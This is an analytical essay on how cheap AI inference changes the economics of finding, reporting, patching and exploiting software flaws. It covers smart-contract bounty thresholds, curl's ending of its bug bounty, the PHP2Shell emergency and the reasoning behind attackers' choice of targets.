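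The attacker's larger payout also funds more searching. Gervais and Zhou calculate that a $100,000 theft would pay for 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for 3,300. Attackers who reinvest can therefore expand their searching much faster than bounty hunters who do the same.

The dollar thresholds are probably too low. Gervais and Zhou describe $3 as the 95th-percentile cost of an o3-pro run, but the average run cost $3.59. Their formulas also assume that the agent always finds the flaw when there is one. Including o3-pro's 54% success rate raises the attacker's threshold to between $7,600 and $11,100, depending on how often the two sides fail on the same contracts. The hunter's threshold rises in proportion, so it is still ten times the attacker's.

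The formulas leave out the cost of laundering stolen money and the risk of prison, which do narrow the gap. If together they offset half of what a thief takes, the attacker's threshold doubles to $12,000 and the hunter's is only five times as high.

### A search of 2,849 contracts

The 0.1% figure for ρ is an assumption, but a later experiment produced a similar figure. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran agents on contracts with no known flaws, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They narrowed the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months to 2,849 that had public source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 at stake.

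One pass with GPT-5 over all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two flaws, a rate of about 0.07%, and wrote exploits that took $3,694 in simulation. This rate counts only flaws that the agent could exploit, so it needs no further correction for failed runs.

On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, a profit of $109. That assumes no competition. If an equally good rival found half the flaws first, average revenue would drop to about $920 per flaw and the search would lose money. A bounty hunter paid 10% of the $1,847 would have received $185 per flaw even without a rival. The cost per flaw is very uncertain because it is based on two finds. The long-run average for similar contracts could plausibly be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000.

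There was no bounty to collect in these two cases. The first contract's developers never replied, and Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developers of the second. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in the first contract, an anonymous outsider recovered it and returned it to its owners. In the second, a thief found the flaw four days after the agent did and took about $1,000. Two cases are weak evidence, but other people found both flaws independently at about the same time, a far higher rate of rediscovery than Ozment's minimum of 7.7%.

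Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall sharply. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70%, which they say gives an attacker about 3.4 times as many successes for the same money as six months earlier. This overstates the saving in a real search because, as they note, most of the $3,476 went on contracts where the agent found nothing. Skipping unpromising contracts would save more than shortening successful runs, which does little to reduce that spending.

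Large prizes matter more to attackers than the typical profit. On a separate set of thefts that took place after the models were trained, agents succeeded in 19 cases worth $4.6 million in total, and two of those cases accounted for 92% of the money. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended on how much the contract held and had no meaningful link to how complicated the theft was. A sensible attacker would therefore scan the richest contracts first, and the owners of those contracts have the most to gain from scanning them before anyone else does.

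### Starting a search late

Gervais and Zhou also simulated what happens when a defender starts scanning late. For 19 of the thefts, they measured the attack window, the time between the flaw's appearance on the blockchain and the theft. The simulation repeatedly picks a window and a recorded running time at random and counts how often the agent would have finished before the theft.

According to the abstract, the chance of success falls from 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week's delay. The higher range appears to be the chance of finishing in time, whether or not the agent finds anything, while the lower range also requires the agent to produce a working exploit. With no delay, o3-pro has an 85.9% chance of finishing in time, and multiplying that by its 54% success rate gives 46.5%. On a like-for-like basis, a week's delay therefore cuts o3-pro's success rate from 46.5%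 to 21.0%, a fall of just over half rather than the three-quarters implied by comparing 85.9% with 21.0%.

Most of that loss comes on the first day, which lowers the chance to 27.0%. According to the paper, half of the windows last longer than 24 days. If so, at least half would still be open after a week, but the simulation implies only 39%. The results would fit if the paper meant 24 hours.

Gervais and Zhou also state that o3-pro would remain profitable with a 30-day delay when 0.1% of contracts are flawed. Their assumptions rule this out. They cap revenue at $20,000 per exploit, so after only a week's delay a scan brings in at most 0.1% × 21% × $20,000 = $4.20. The scan costs more than $6, including their $3 allowance for overheads. One of their captions puts the required share of flawed contracts at 0.6%, which is more believable.

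The windows come from thefts that happened before such agents were common, and Gervais and Zhou accept that the data would no longer apply if attackers had the agent too. An owner can avoid racing thieves to a flaw by scanning the code before release, but a bounty hunter usually can't see the code until thieves can see it too.

### Reports that cost almost nothing to send

On a blockchain, an agent can prove a flaw by showing that its exploit moved money. In most other software, a person has to read the report and decide whether the flaw is real, and the sender doesn't pay for that person's time.

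Curl's bug bounty has paid an average of about $1,220 per confirmed flaw. At that rate, a report that takes a day and $500 of work is worth sending only if it has at least a 41% chance of being right, while one that an AI model writes for $1 needs only a 1 in 1,220 chance. Cheaper inference therefore gives bounty hunters a reason to send reports they have hardly checked.

The curl team confirmed more than 15% of bug reports in earlier years but less than 5% in 2025, according to Stenberg. It went from checking six or seven reports per real flaw to checking more than 20. If each report took an hour of a programmer's time at $100 an hour (an invented but modest figure), the cost of triage would have risen from about $650 per real flaw to more than $2,000, well above the average reward.

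False reports can also take longer to reject than one might expect. In a talk covered by LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg gave the example of a May 2025 report that announced a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of a web protocol. Maintainers who ask the sender of such a report a question tend to end up talking to "a proxy for a bot" and getting an apology written by a model.

Honest, correct reports can also overwhelm a bounty programme if many of them are duplicates. Suppose a programme pays $6,000 per flaw and 0.1% of its contracts have one, so the average prize per contract is $6. At $3 a scan, two hunters can scan every contract and collectively break even. At $0.30 a scan, 20 can. If they all use the same model and find the same flaws, the programme receives 20 reports of each flaw instead of two, and no additional flaws. Hunters still spend a total of $6 per contract,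 so the lower price only produces more duplicates. Real hunters use different tools and find different flaws, but the more they rely on the same few models, the more their reports will overlap.

Some people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. A $60 deposit, returned if the report was right, would have made it unprofitable to send anything with less than about a 5% chance of earning the average reward. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and because it would deter some people with real flaws to report.

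### Curl without a bounty

Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Since April 2019, its bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg considered it a success until false reports came to dominate. He suspected that the money was a large part of the problem. The figures he got from HackerOne only partly support this, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no meaningful increase in reports.

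Fewer reports came in at first, but by April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that both their number and their quality had risen. According to a summary of the post, the team was again confirming about 15 or 16% of reports, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI. In May, he wrote in *The pressure* that curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He reported in *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026 that curl had received about ten a day for several days that month.

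Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the people who sent false reports. Models were also getting better at the time, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing the reward.

Curl received more valid reports than ever with b at zero, which does not fit Gervais and Zhou's model. In the model, the hunter's break-even value is then infinite, so nobody should look for flaws in curl except to exploit them. Some of the people and companies searching evidently want something other than a bounty. AISLE, for example, advertises its AI scanner with lists of the flaws it has found in open-source projects, and Anthropic scans such projects for free. The tenfold gap between attackers and hunters therefore matters less for famous projects, where finding a flaw brings publicity, than for obscure ones, where money may be the only reason to look.

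The curl project received more free vulnerability reports than its maintainers could handle, so they accepted none in July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He said he would be surprised if it had given attackers an edge, though he couldn't yet know. He had promised to stay available to paying customers that month, but no new company signed up for a support contract.

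In October the curl project went further and asked people to report flaws below high severity in public, where volunteers could help assess them, because such flaws accounted for more than 90% of the reports it had received in recent years. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. He expects the work per report to stay the same but hopes more people will share it. The project couldn't simply dismiss minor flaws, because another organisation can add them to the public CVE register if curl refuses to.

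By then the reports, most of which had been wrong in 2025, were causing a different kind of work. Real but ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch that Anthropic's scanner sent in November, compared with about 43% of the reports that curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg complained that the reports were far too long, and most of the fixes still took human effort even when the scanner had proposed a patch. Another 25 findings, all of low severity, arrived four weeks later, and the team put them off until after its next release, according to *Daniel's week* for 5 December 2026.

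Maintainers may not spend less total time on triage if bug reports become more accurate. They can dismiss an obviously false report in a minute, while a true report of a trivial bug requires them to understand, rate and usually fix the bug.

### How larger programmes responded

Companies with far more staff than curl have also restricted what they accept. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In August, Apple capped open reports after unchecked AI findings filled its review queue, which raised concerns about delays to credible reports (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).

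Google went furthest. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source programme until 2027, because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had complained in March about invented bugs and low-impact issues. Poireault explains that during the pause Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the outside code and tools that go into its software), and that its other bounty programmes remain open. Google also pointed researchers to a scheme that rewards patches.

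AI can also reduce the work of triage. HackenProof, a bounty platform, now triages 70% of submissions without a human and aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). Reaching 85% would halve the share that people have to read, from 30% to 15%, so submissions could double without adding to their work. HackerOne's submissions rose 22% in a single quarter, and at that rate they would double in less than a year. Automatic triage helps less if it rejects real flaws, because those flaws stay open and their finders may lose patience with the programme.

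Caps, pauses and queues affect only people who report what they find. A thief who finds a flaw doesn't have to convince an overworked engineer that it is real. This burden of cheap searching therefore falls almost entirely on defenders. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that their break-even formulas leave out human triage, among other costs.

An owner can avoid part of this burden by running the same models itself. It can then choose how many findings to generate, remove duplicates before anyone reads them, and stop when its staff have enough to do. Bounties are still useful for flaws that the owner's tools miss, but a bounty that pays for anything an off-the-shelf model can find mostly gives the owner more reports to process.

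### What exploit prices reveal

Outside smart contracts, nobody can look up what a flaw is worth. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the dollar impact of AI attackers and defenders on real systems, which requires a price for each flaw. Bounties provide one set of prices, and exploit brokers, who buy working exploits and resell them to customers who want to use them, provide another.

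Brokers' top prices for exploits are hundreds of times higher than most bounties. Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* puts the top price at $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million today. The most expensive exploits take over a modern smartphone without the owner tapping anything, and exploits for Chrome and Safari sell for about $3 million.

Vlcek argues from these prices that AI has not turned flaw-finding into a commodity, since the extra supply would have pushed prices down. He thinks a flaw is worth more when fewer people know about it. When everyone uses the same few models, they all find the same flaws, which soon become worthless, while the flaws those models miss become more valuable. This fits the evidence that different models find different flaws, and it explains how exploits can be expensive even when flaws are cheap to find.

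Vlcek writes for AISLE, whose business is finding flaws that other tools miss, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The prices are also weaker evidence than they look, because a broker's advertised maximum is an offer meant to attract sellers and may not match what anyone has been paid. Three prices over ten years can't show how AI affected them. The rise from $1.5 million to $9 million is about 20% a year, and most of it could have happened before AI models were any good at this work.

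Even if the prices are accurate, they could be rising because customers want more exploits or because phone makers have made their products harder to attack. A phone exploit usually combines several flaws and has to work reliably, so its price covers much more than finding a single flaw. If attackers have to pay six times as much as in 2016 to break into a phone, that may be a success for defenders. Apple and Google, each of which can protect a huge number of phones with one patch, would have raised the cost of attack faster than better tools lowered it.

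Vlcek also treats the price as a cautious estimate of expected losses, reasoning that nobody would pay $9 million without expecting to take more than that from the victims. This reasoning works for a criminal gang but not for a government that buys a phone exploit to read a minister's messages, because the government doesn't gain money and the victim's loss has no obvious dollar value.

Vlcek says the most dangerous flaws for an ordinary company are in products such as email gateways, file-transfer tools and the devices that let staff connect from home. His example is MOVEit, a file-transfer program in which an ordinary kind of mistake let attackers into thousands of organisations and caused billions of dollars in losses. Falling prices for exploits in such products would be much stronger evidence that cheap AI is helping attackers than rising prices for phone exploits are that it isn't helping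 them. Vlcek gives no prices for exploits in these products.

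## The time between finding a flaw and repairing it

After someone finds a flaw, cheap inference speeds up some parts of the repair a great deal and barely affects the rest.

### Five steps from report to repair

The makers of a program confirm that a reported flaw is real, then write, test and publish a patch. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch. For the dentists' booking program, one company does everything up to publication, and 5,000 practices each have to do the installation.

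The project behind PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites, already uses AI to help confirm flaws by checking reports and grouping those that share a cause. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) adds that "a person makes every call and works on every patch". Between July and mid-October 2026, the security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, or about seven for each published flaw.

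AI has probably shortened patch writing more than any other step. The best evidence on cost comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch planted flaws in real software without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The average task cost about $152, which would buy an hour and a half of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and a patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for real flaws.

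DARPA's total counts a flaw as patched if any one of the seven systems patched it. Their combined rate of four-fifths of the flaws they found is therefore not directly comparable with the 23.4% that GPT-5.5 scored on smart contracts, and a company that buys one such system should expect a lower rate than four-fifths. The 77% and 61% in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* are also combined results.

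Testing patches is harder to hand over to AI agents. Agents often broke the service they were repairing, both in CyberChainBench and in Balassone and colleagues' matches. Sometimes every available patch breaks something, and somebody has to decide which customers will suffer. A model can list the options quickly, but customers may still reject the choice.

Before developers publish a patch for widely used software, they share it secretly with the companies that distribute or host the software, so that those companies are ready on release day. Developers spend most of this process waiting for the slowest company, and using more tokens doesn't shorten the wait.

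After a patch is released, thousands of separate owners have to install it. On the day of PHP's emergency release in October, operators were working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An agent with access to a company's machines could answer those three questions in minutes, so cheap inference could remove some of the delay. It can't shorten the wait for a maintenance night, or for a firewall maker to pass on a patch for software inside its product.

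### Why a published patch helps attackers

A patch changes the code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see roughly where the flaw was. An attacker then knows that a flaw exists and doesn't have to search the whole program for it. GPT-5.5 had a similar head start in CyberChainBench, where an exploit attempt cost $2.39 on average.

Security researchers call a flaw that attackers use after its publication an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day. Cheap AI should help attackers with n-days in particular, because the hardest part of the search is already done. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looked for this effect in records from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) gives that report's main figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

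The number of flaws published each month more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months, or about 17.6 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 10.6 a month. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, which accounts for three of the seven extra flaws. By subtraction, n-days rose from between two and three a month to between six and seven, so they grew much faster, although from a low base.

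Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements because that is easier than discovering new flaws. The data record which flaws attackers used but not which tools they had, and the doubling in the number of published flaws also gives attackers more to choose from. Attackers were known to be using only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026.

High-risk flaws account for the entire increase. In 2025, attackers used 28 flaws that Google rates as high-risk, and in the first eight months of 2026 they used 75. The rate for all other flaws was 8.25 a month in both periods.

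AI-found flaws are a poor explanation for that. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest, and Markovic's title is based on this difference. But 39% of the AI-found flaws were low-risk and 58% medium-risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the others, which leaves 3% above medium in both groups. By these figures, a smaller share of the flaws AI finds are trivial, but no larger share are among the worst. Google attributes most of the difference to researchers usually pointing their agents at important software.

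### How fast each side moves

Defenders may have only days to repair a flaw once it is published. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which lets support staff control other people's computers. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its publication in February 2026, and five more within seven days.

Older records offer a larger sample and a stated method. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), the Google-owned security firm Mandiant reviewed the flaws that attackers were first known to use in 2023. Of these, 41 were n-days, meaning flaws first exploited after a patch was available. Attackers used 12% of the n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

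Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how long companies took to patch flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. After a patch came out, 85% of the flaws were still open at 30 days, half at 55 days, and 8% at one year. Companies had the most reason to patch these flaws quickly, so ordinary flaws probably stay open longer.

The two datasets indicate that defenders were already too slow before AI agents could write exploits. In 2023, attackers exploited more than half of Mandiant's n-days within a month, by which time owners had fixed only about one in seven of the flaws on the government's list. The datasets don't show how likely a particular machine is to be attacked, because they cover different flaws and Mandiant's n-days include only those that somebody attacked.

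### An exploit in one day

Suppose a software maker publishes a patch on day 0. Attackers need E days to build a working exploit from it, and a customer needs I days to install it. The customer is exposed for

max(0, I − E)

days. If E is 20 and I is 30, that makes ten days. The table shows what happens when AI cuts the exploit time to one day and when the customer then manages to install patches three times as fast.

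| | Exploit ready on day 20 | Exploit ready on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch installed on day 30 | 10 days | 29 days |
| Patch installed on day 10 | 0 days | 9 days |

Faster exploits nearly triple the exposure, and installing the fix three times as fast returns it to about its original level. After that, attackers gain almost nothing from more speed, because cutting the time to develop an exploit from one day to one hour adds less than a day of exposure. Each day the customer saves on installation removes a full day.

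In practice, customers install patches on different days. If installation times vary widely around the same averages, following an exponential distribution, the average exposure goes from 15 days to 29 and then down to 9. Faster exploits add less to the average than they would if everyone installed on the same day, because the slow installers were already exposed when exploits took 20 days. Most of the harm in that case comes from a minority of customers who take months to install.

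### When finding a flaw first does harm

These calculations start from the day of the patch. Rescorla doubted the value of looking for flaws at all, because if nobody finds a flaw, there is no patch for attackers to study. His objection becomes stronger as exploits become cheaper to develop.

Let q be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw without help, and assume that such an attacker would use it for 100 days before anyone noticed. Leaving the flaw alone then results in 100q days of exposure on average. Finding and patching it results in I − E days, the time customers take to install the patch minus the time attackers take to build an exploit. If installation takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, finding the flaw reduces exposure when q is above 10%. If the exploit takes only one day, the threshold rises to 29%, and a defender who finds a flaw with a q of 20% adds nine days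 of exposure. Cutting installation to ten days as well lowers the threshold to 9%.

A day of exposure may also do more damage when the flaw is public than when it is secret. Spies tend to use a secret exploit sparingly because each use risks revealing it. By contrast, six groups were using the BeyondTrust flaw within a week. If a day of public exposure does five times as much damage, 29 days of it are as harmful as 145 days of secret exposure. In that case, finding the flaw does net harm even if an attacker was certain to find it.

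There are two reasons to search anyway. Rediscovery seems to have become more common since people started using the same models, which raises q. More importantly, somebody honest may find and publish the flaw a few months later even if the first defender doesn't look. Customers then go through the same patch gap either way, and searching early only removes the months of secret risk before it. Searching therefore does harm only when the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden for good, which becomes rarer as more people search.

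Who installs the patch also matters. A company that runs its own software online can repair a flaw on its servers within hours and publish nothing that would help an attacker. Google notes that such companies often fix AI-found flaws without entering them in the public register. For these companies, I is close to zero and finding a flaw first almost always helps. Rescorla's objection applies mainly to software that thousands of other people have to update.

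Patches can also take longer to install as flaws are discovered faster. A firm whose software accounts for one in a thousand published flaws had about five to patch in January 2026 and eleven in August. If its staff could handle only eight a month, a queue would start to form and every patch in it would take longer to install. Software makers can reduce this delay by combining fixes. Curl's October release fixed 22 flaws, and installing it took no more work than installing a release that fixed one.

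### The PHP emergency

Nearly every problem in the five steps occurred in October 2026, when two flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, left much of the web open to attack. The PHP Foundation traces the first to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in years. A developer fixing one of the audit's findings noticed signs of a deeper problem. Colleagues worked out that it might in theory let an attacker take over a server, but nobody found a concrete way to do it.

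The developers had several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers or requiring code changes to many add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree and repeatedly stopped and restarted work over several months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure" and also blames a lack of people. Free AI-written patches would hardly have helped, since the team was already struggling to choose between the fixes it had.

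AI-assisted research ended the delay. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP through an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that the old problem did allow an attacker to take over a server. OpenAI separately reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. Three finds in two weeks, after two years without one, suggest a very high q. They weren't fully independent, though, because Calif and OpenAI were examining PHP under the same programme.

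Everyone at the Foundation who worked on security then made the fix their top priority, eventually working through weekends and around the clock. The public release still came 71 days after Calif's report. During that time, the large hosting companies received the patch in secret so that they could protect the most servers on the first day.

According to the Foundation, the two flaws stayed secret until 20 October, when their register numbers began to circulate online at around 15:00 UTC. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had also published a video of its exploit by mistake, and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but couldn't publish immediately because distributors were still preparing their packages. Early on 21 October, one distributor,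 Chainguard, released its version before the others. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment.

Owners who couldn't patch yet could still disconnect their systems. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to Greig. Disconnecting reduces exposure to zero but causes an outage, so it makes sense for a few hours but not for a 30-day patch gap.

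### Who had patched and who attacked

Operators installed the patch at very different speeds. DreamHost, a large hosting company, had updated its entire network by the next day, according to the running collection of reports in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. PHP's developers no longer issue fixes for versions older than 8.2. In a VirusTotal survey of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000, or 15%, openly reported one of these unsupported versions. Only 85,000 reported the latest release available before the emergency. Many servers don't reveal their version, and some distributors repair old versions themselves, so the survey can't show how many machines were vulnerable.

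Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw before the patch came out. Security firms run decoy servers, known as honeypots, to record what attackers try. Amazon later found an attempt on one of its decoys from 17 October, four days before the patch, and couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first attempt on its decoys to 21:57 UTC on 20 October, seven hours after the leak and sixteen before the patch. In the terms of the worked example, E was negative. But neither record proves that anyone had a working exploit, because Amazon couldn't say whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system, and OffSeq's decoys couldn't be broken into.

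*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. By 26 October, decoys run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own decoys, which he had set up to make the attack easier. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

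Two days later, news of real victims emerged. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that on 25 October the Israeli firm Dream found traces of an attack on 25 servers in four countries. Three of the servers were in a network affiliated with the US government. Dream suspects a group linked to China and found AI tools on the attackers' equipment. The servers were all one vendor's firewalls. They contained a version of PHP too old for the PHP project's patches, so their owners depended on the vendor for a fix.

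These attackers picked about 240 targets from the roughly 19,000 such firewalls on the internet, and took over about a tenth of those targets. That was a success for the attackers, but far from the collapse people had feared.

The October patch was also incomplete. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a further flaw had reopened the route the patch was supposed to close. Owners who had installed the patch within hours had to repair their systems again.

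### Emergency or overreaction

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or whether the security industry had overreacted to PHP2Shell and other AI-discovered flaws. The small number of known victims supports the second view. Whittaker (2026), who admits expecting a wave of mass break-ins, writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that none came because the flaws were hard to exploit and stayed largely secret while the biggest hosts patched them.

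The first reason makes the emergency look justified, because the hurried patching may be why so little happened. The second was mostly luck. A reliable exploit was also possible, since the head of the security firm Trail of Bits described his company's unpublished one as "production-grade" and said it worked on standard server set-ups. Still, attackers evidently found building one harder than fearful commentators had assumed, so the worked example, which assumes an exploit takes one day, is too pessimistic for some flaws. For BeyondTrust, that assumption would have been off by three days at most.

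It is also hard to say whether finding the flaws did more good than harm. They had been in PHP for more than a decade with no known victims, and attackers compromised the 25 servers after AI-assisted researchers had found the flaws. But someone attacked Amazon's decoy before the patch or the leak. If that attacker discovered the flaw independently, leaving it alone would have been worse. If the details were stolen from someone preparing the patch, the search caused the attack. Amazon doesn't know which happened.

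### Choosing the moment

Attackers choose when to strike and pay for computing only then, while a defender who uses AI to watch for intruders pays for every hour, even when nothing happens. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against AISI's harder test network cost about $50. If an AI monitor cost $2 an hour (an invented figure), a year of monitoring would cost $17,520, about as much as 350 such runs.

A tenfold fall in price cuts the cost of the attack to $5 and the cost of monitoring to $1,752. Monitoring still costs about 350 times as much as an attack, but the change matters more to the defender. Almost any criminal could already afford $50, while a firm that couldn't justify $17,520 may well be able to afford $1,752. The ratio also counts only one attacker, and the same monitoring covers all of them. A company that faces 350 serious attempts a year spends about as much on monitoring as its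 attackers together spend on computing.

Defenders can save more by using their best model only on the most suspicious activity. Suppose a strong model costs $20 an hour, or $175,200 a year if it runs constantly. If a cheap filter selects the most suspicious 1% of activity for the model to check, the total drops to $1,752 plus the cost of the filter. However, an attacker who knows how the filter works may try to stay in the other 99%.

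Cheap inference also removes part of the benefit of attacking at night. Keeping one human analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, while an AI monitor costs the same to run at any hour. Someone still has to act on its warnings unless the company lets it disconnect machines without approval, in which case a false alarm can shut down the business.

Waiting affects attackers and defenders differently. If compute costs fall tenfold in a year, an attacker who postpones a $50 attack until then will pay $5, while a defender who postpones monitoring is unprotected in the meantime. But an attacker who already has an exploit can lose it at any time if someone else finds and patches the flaw. The faster defenders search, the riskier it is for an attacker to hold an exploit back for the best moment.

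Defenders also get to choose the timing of one step, the release of a patch. PHP's team chose an hour that fell in mid-afternoon in western Europe and mid-morning in the eastern United States, and had the large hosts ready beforehand. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the notice in which the team urged users to prepare and reserved the right to release earlier if details leaked. By the time the notice appeared, a leak had shortened the team's preparation by a day.

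## Small firms and their security budgets

The attackers behind the PHP2Shell break-ins tried only a small fraction of the firewalls they could have attacked. Many small firms are safe more because attackers leave them alone than because of any security they have bought. How much danger cheaper AI poses to these firms depends on why attackers have left them alone.

### An attack has to pay

Most people ignore most traditional security advice, which assumes that a determined attacker will try everything and that a defender must therefore block everything. They still come to no regular harm, and Herley (2016) gives two reasons in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. About two billion people were online when he wrote, so even two million criminals would have had a thousand potential victims each. And a criminal who works for money can carry on only if the average attack, including failures, brings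 in more than it costs.

For an attack that uses an AI model, the condition is

pV > c + h.

Here p is the chance of success, V is the money gained from a success, c is the inference cost of an attempt, and h is the average cost of everything else, such as negotiating with the victim, laundering the money and risking arrest. Gervais and Zhou's break-even formula for smart contracts is the same rule with h set to zero.

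Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the stolen money and sends it on by a route that can't be reversed. A mule can make only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of passwords does. Herley also cites a market where hijacked computers sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. At that price, it isn't worth spending even $1 on inference to get one.

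Those prices are about 15 years old and apply to ordinary people's computers. Ransomware, which Herley mentions only in passing, has since given criminals a much better way to make money from access to a company. It was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches up to November 2025.

Herley's argument also limits the idea that an attacker needs only one flaw. The idea holds for an attacker who has already chosen a victim, but someone who attacks a whole population has to profit across all of it, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth, and cheap inference cuts this kind of cost.

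### Inference at $5,000 and at $50

In a hypothetical population of one million firms, an attacker could take at least $1,000 from every firm, at least $10,000 from 100,000 of them, and at least $100,000 from 10,000. One attempt in ten succeeds, so an attempt is profitable on average when V is more than 10(c + h). The table shows the effect of lowering c from $5,000 to $50, with h at $200 and at $5,000.

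| | Inference costs $5,000 | Inference costs $50 | Inference is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h = $200:** smallest takings worth an attempt | $52,000 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Firms worth attacking | 19,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| **h = $5,000:** smallest takings worth an attempt | $100,000 | $50,500 | $50,000 |
| Firms worth attacking | 10,000 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The cheaper inference makes about 21 times as many firms worth attacking if h is $200, but only twice as many if h is $5,000. Making inference free would add just 200 more firms in the $5,000 case, because an attack must still take at least h/p, or $50,000, to be worthwhile.

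Whether $200 or $5,000 per attempt is the more realistic value of h depends on what criminals pay after a break-in, because most of the other costs arise only then. If one attempt in ten succeeds, an h of $200 allows $2,000 for handling each victim, and an h of $5,000 allows $50,000. A launderer who keeps a share of the takings instead of charging a fixed fee creates no floor. If he keeps 30%, the attacker needs victims about 43% richer, but that threshold still falls in proportion to the other costs.

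Attackers can also run out of skilled labour before they run out of profitable victims. Suppose criminals who can negotiate ransoms have time for only 5,000 cases a year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, they can support 50,000 attempts, which would go to the 50,000 richest firms, those worth at least $20,000. Another 350,000 firms would be worth attacking at $50 and $200, but gangs would lack the negotiators to pursue them. Gangs would bid up negotiators' pay, so h would rise as c fell. This protection disappears if AI models can negotiate too.

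### Telling good targets from bad

An attacker can't see V or p from outside, and attempts on the wrong firms eat up the profit from the right ones. Herley treats this as a problem of diagnosis. Suppose that one firm in 10,000 is a viable target, meaning that the attack would work and would pay, and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is

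(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

times as common among viable firms as among the rest. Herley gives mammograms for comparison. They flag about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5, after decades of work and millions of examples. An attacker can apply a stricter test, but it will miss most of the viable firms. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that the share of viable victims worth attacking drops dramatically as such victims get rarer.

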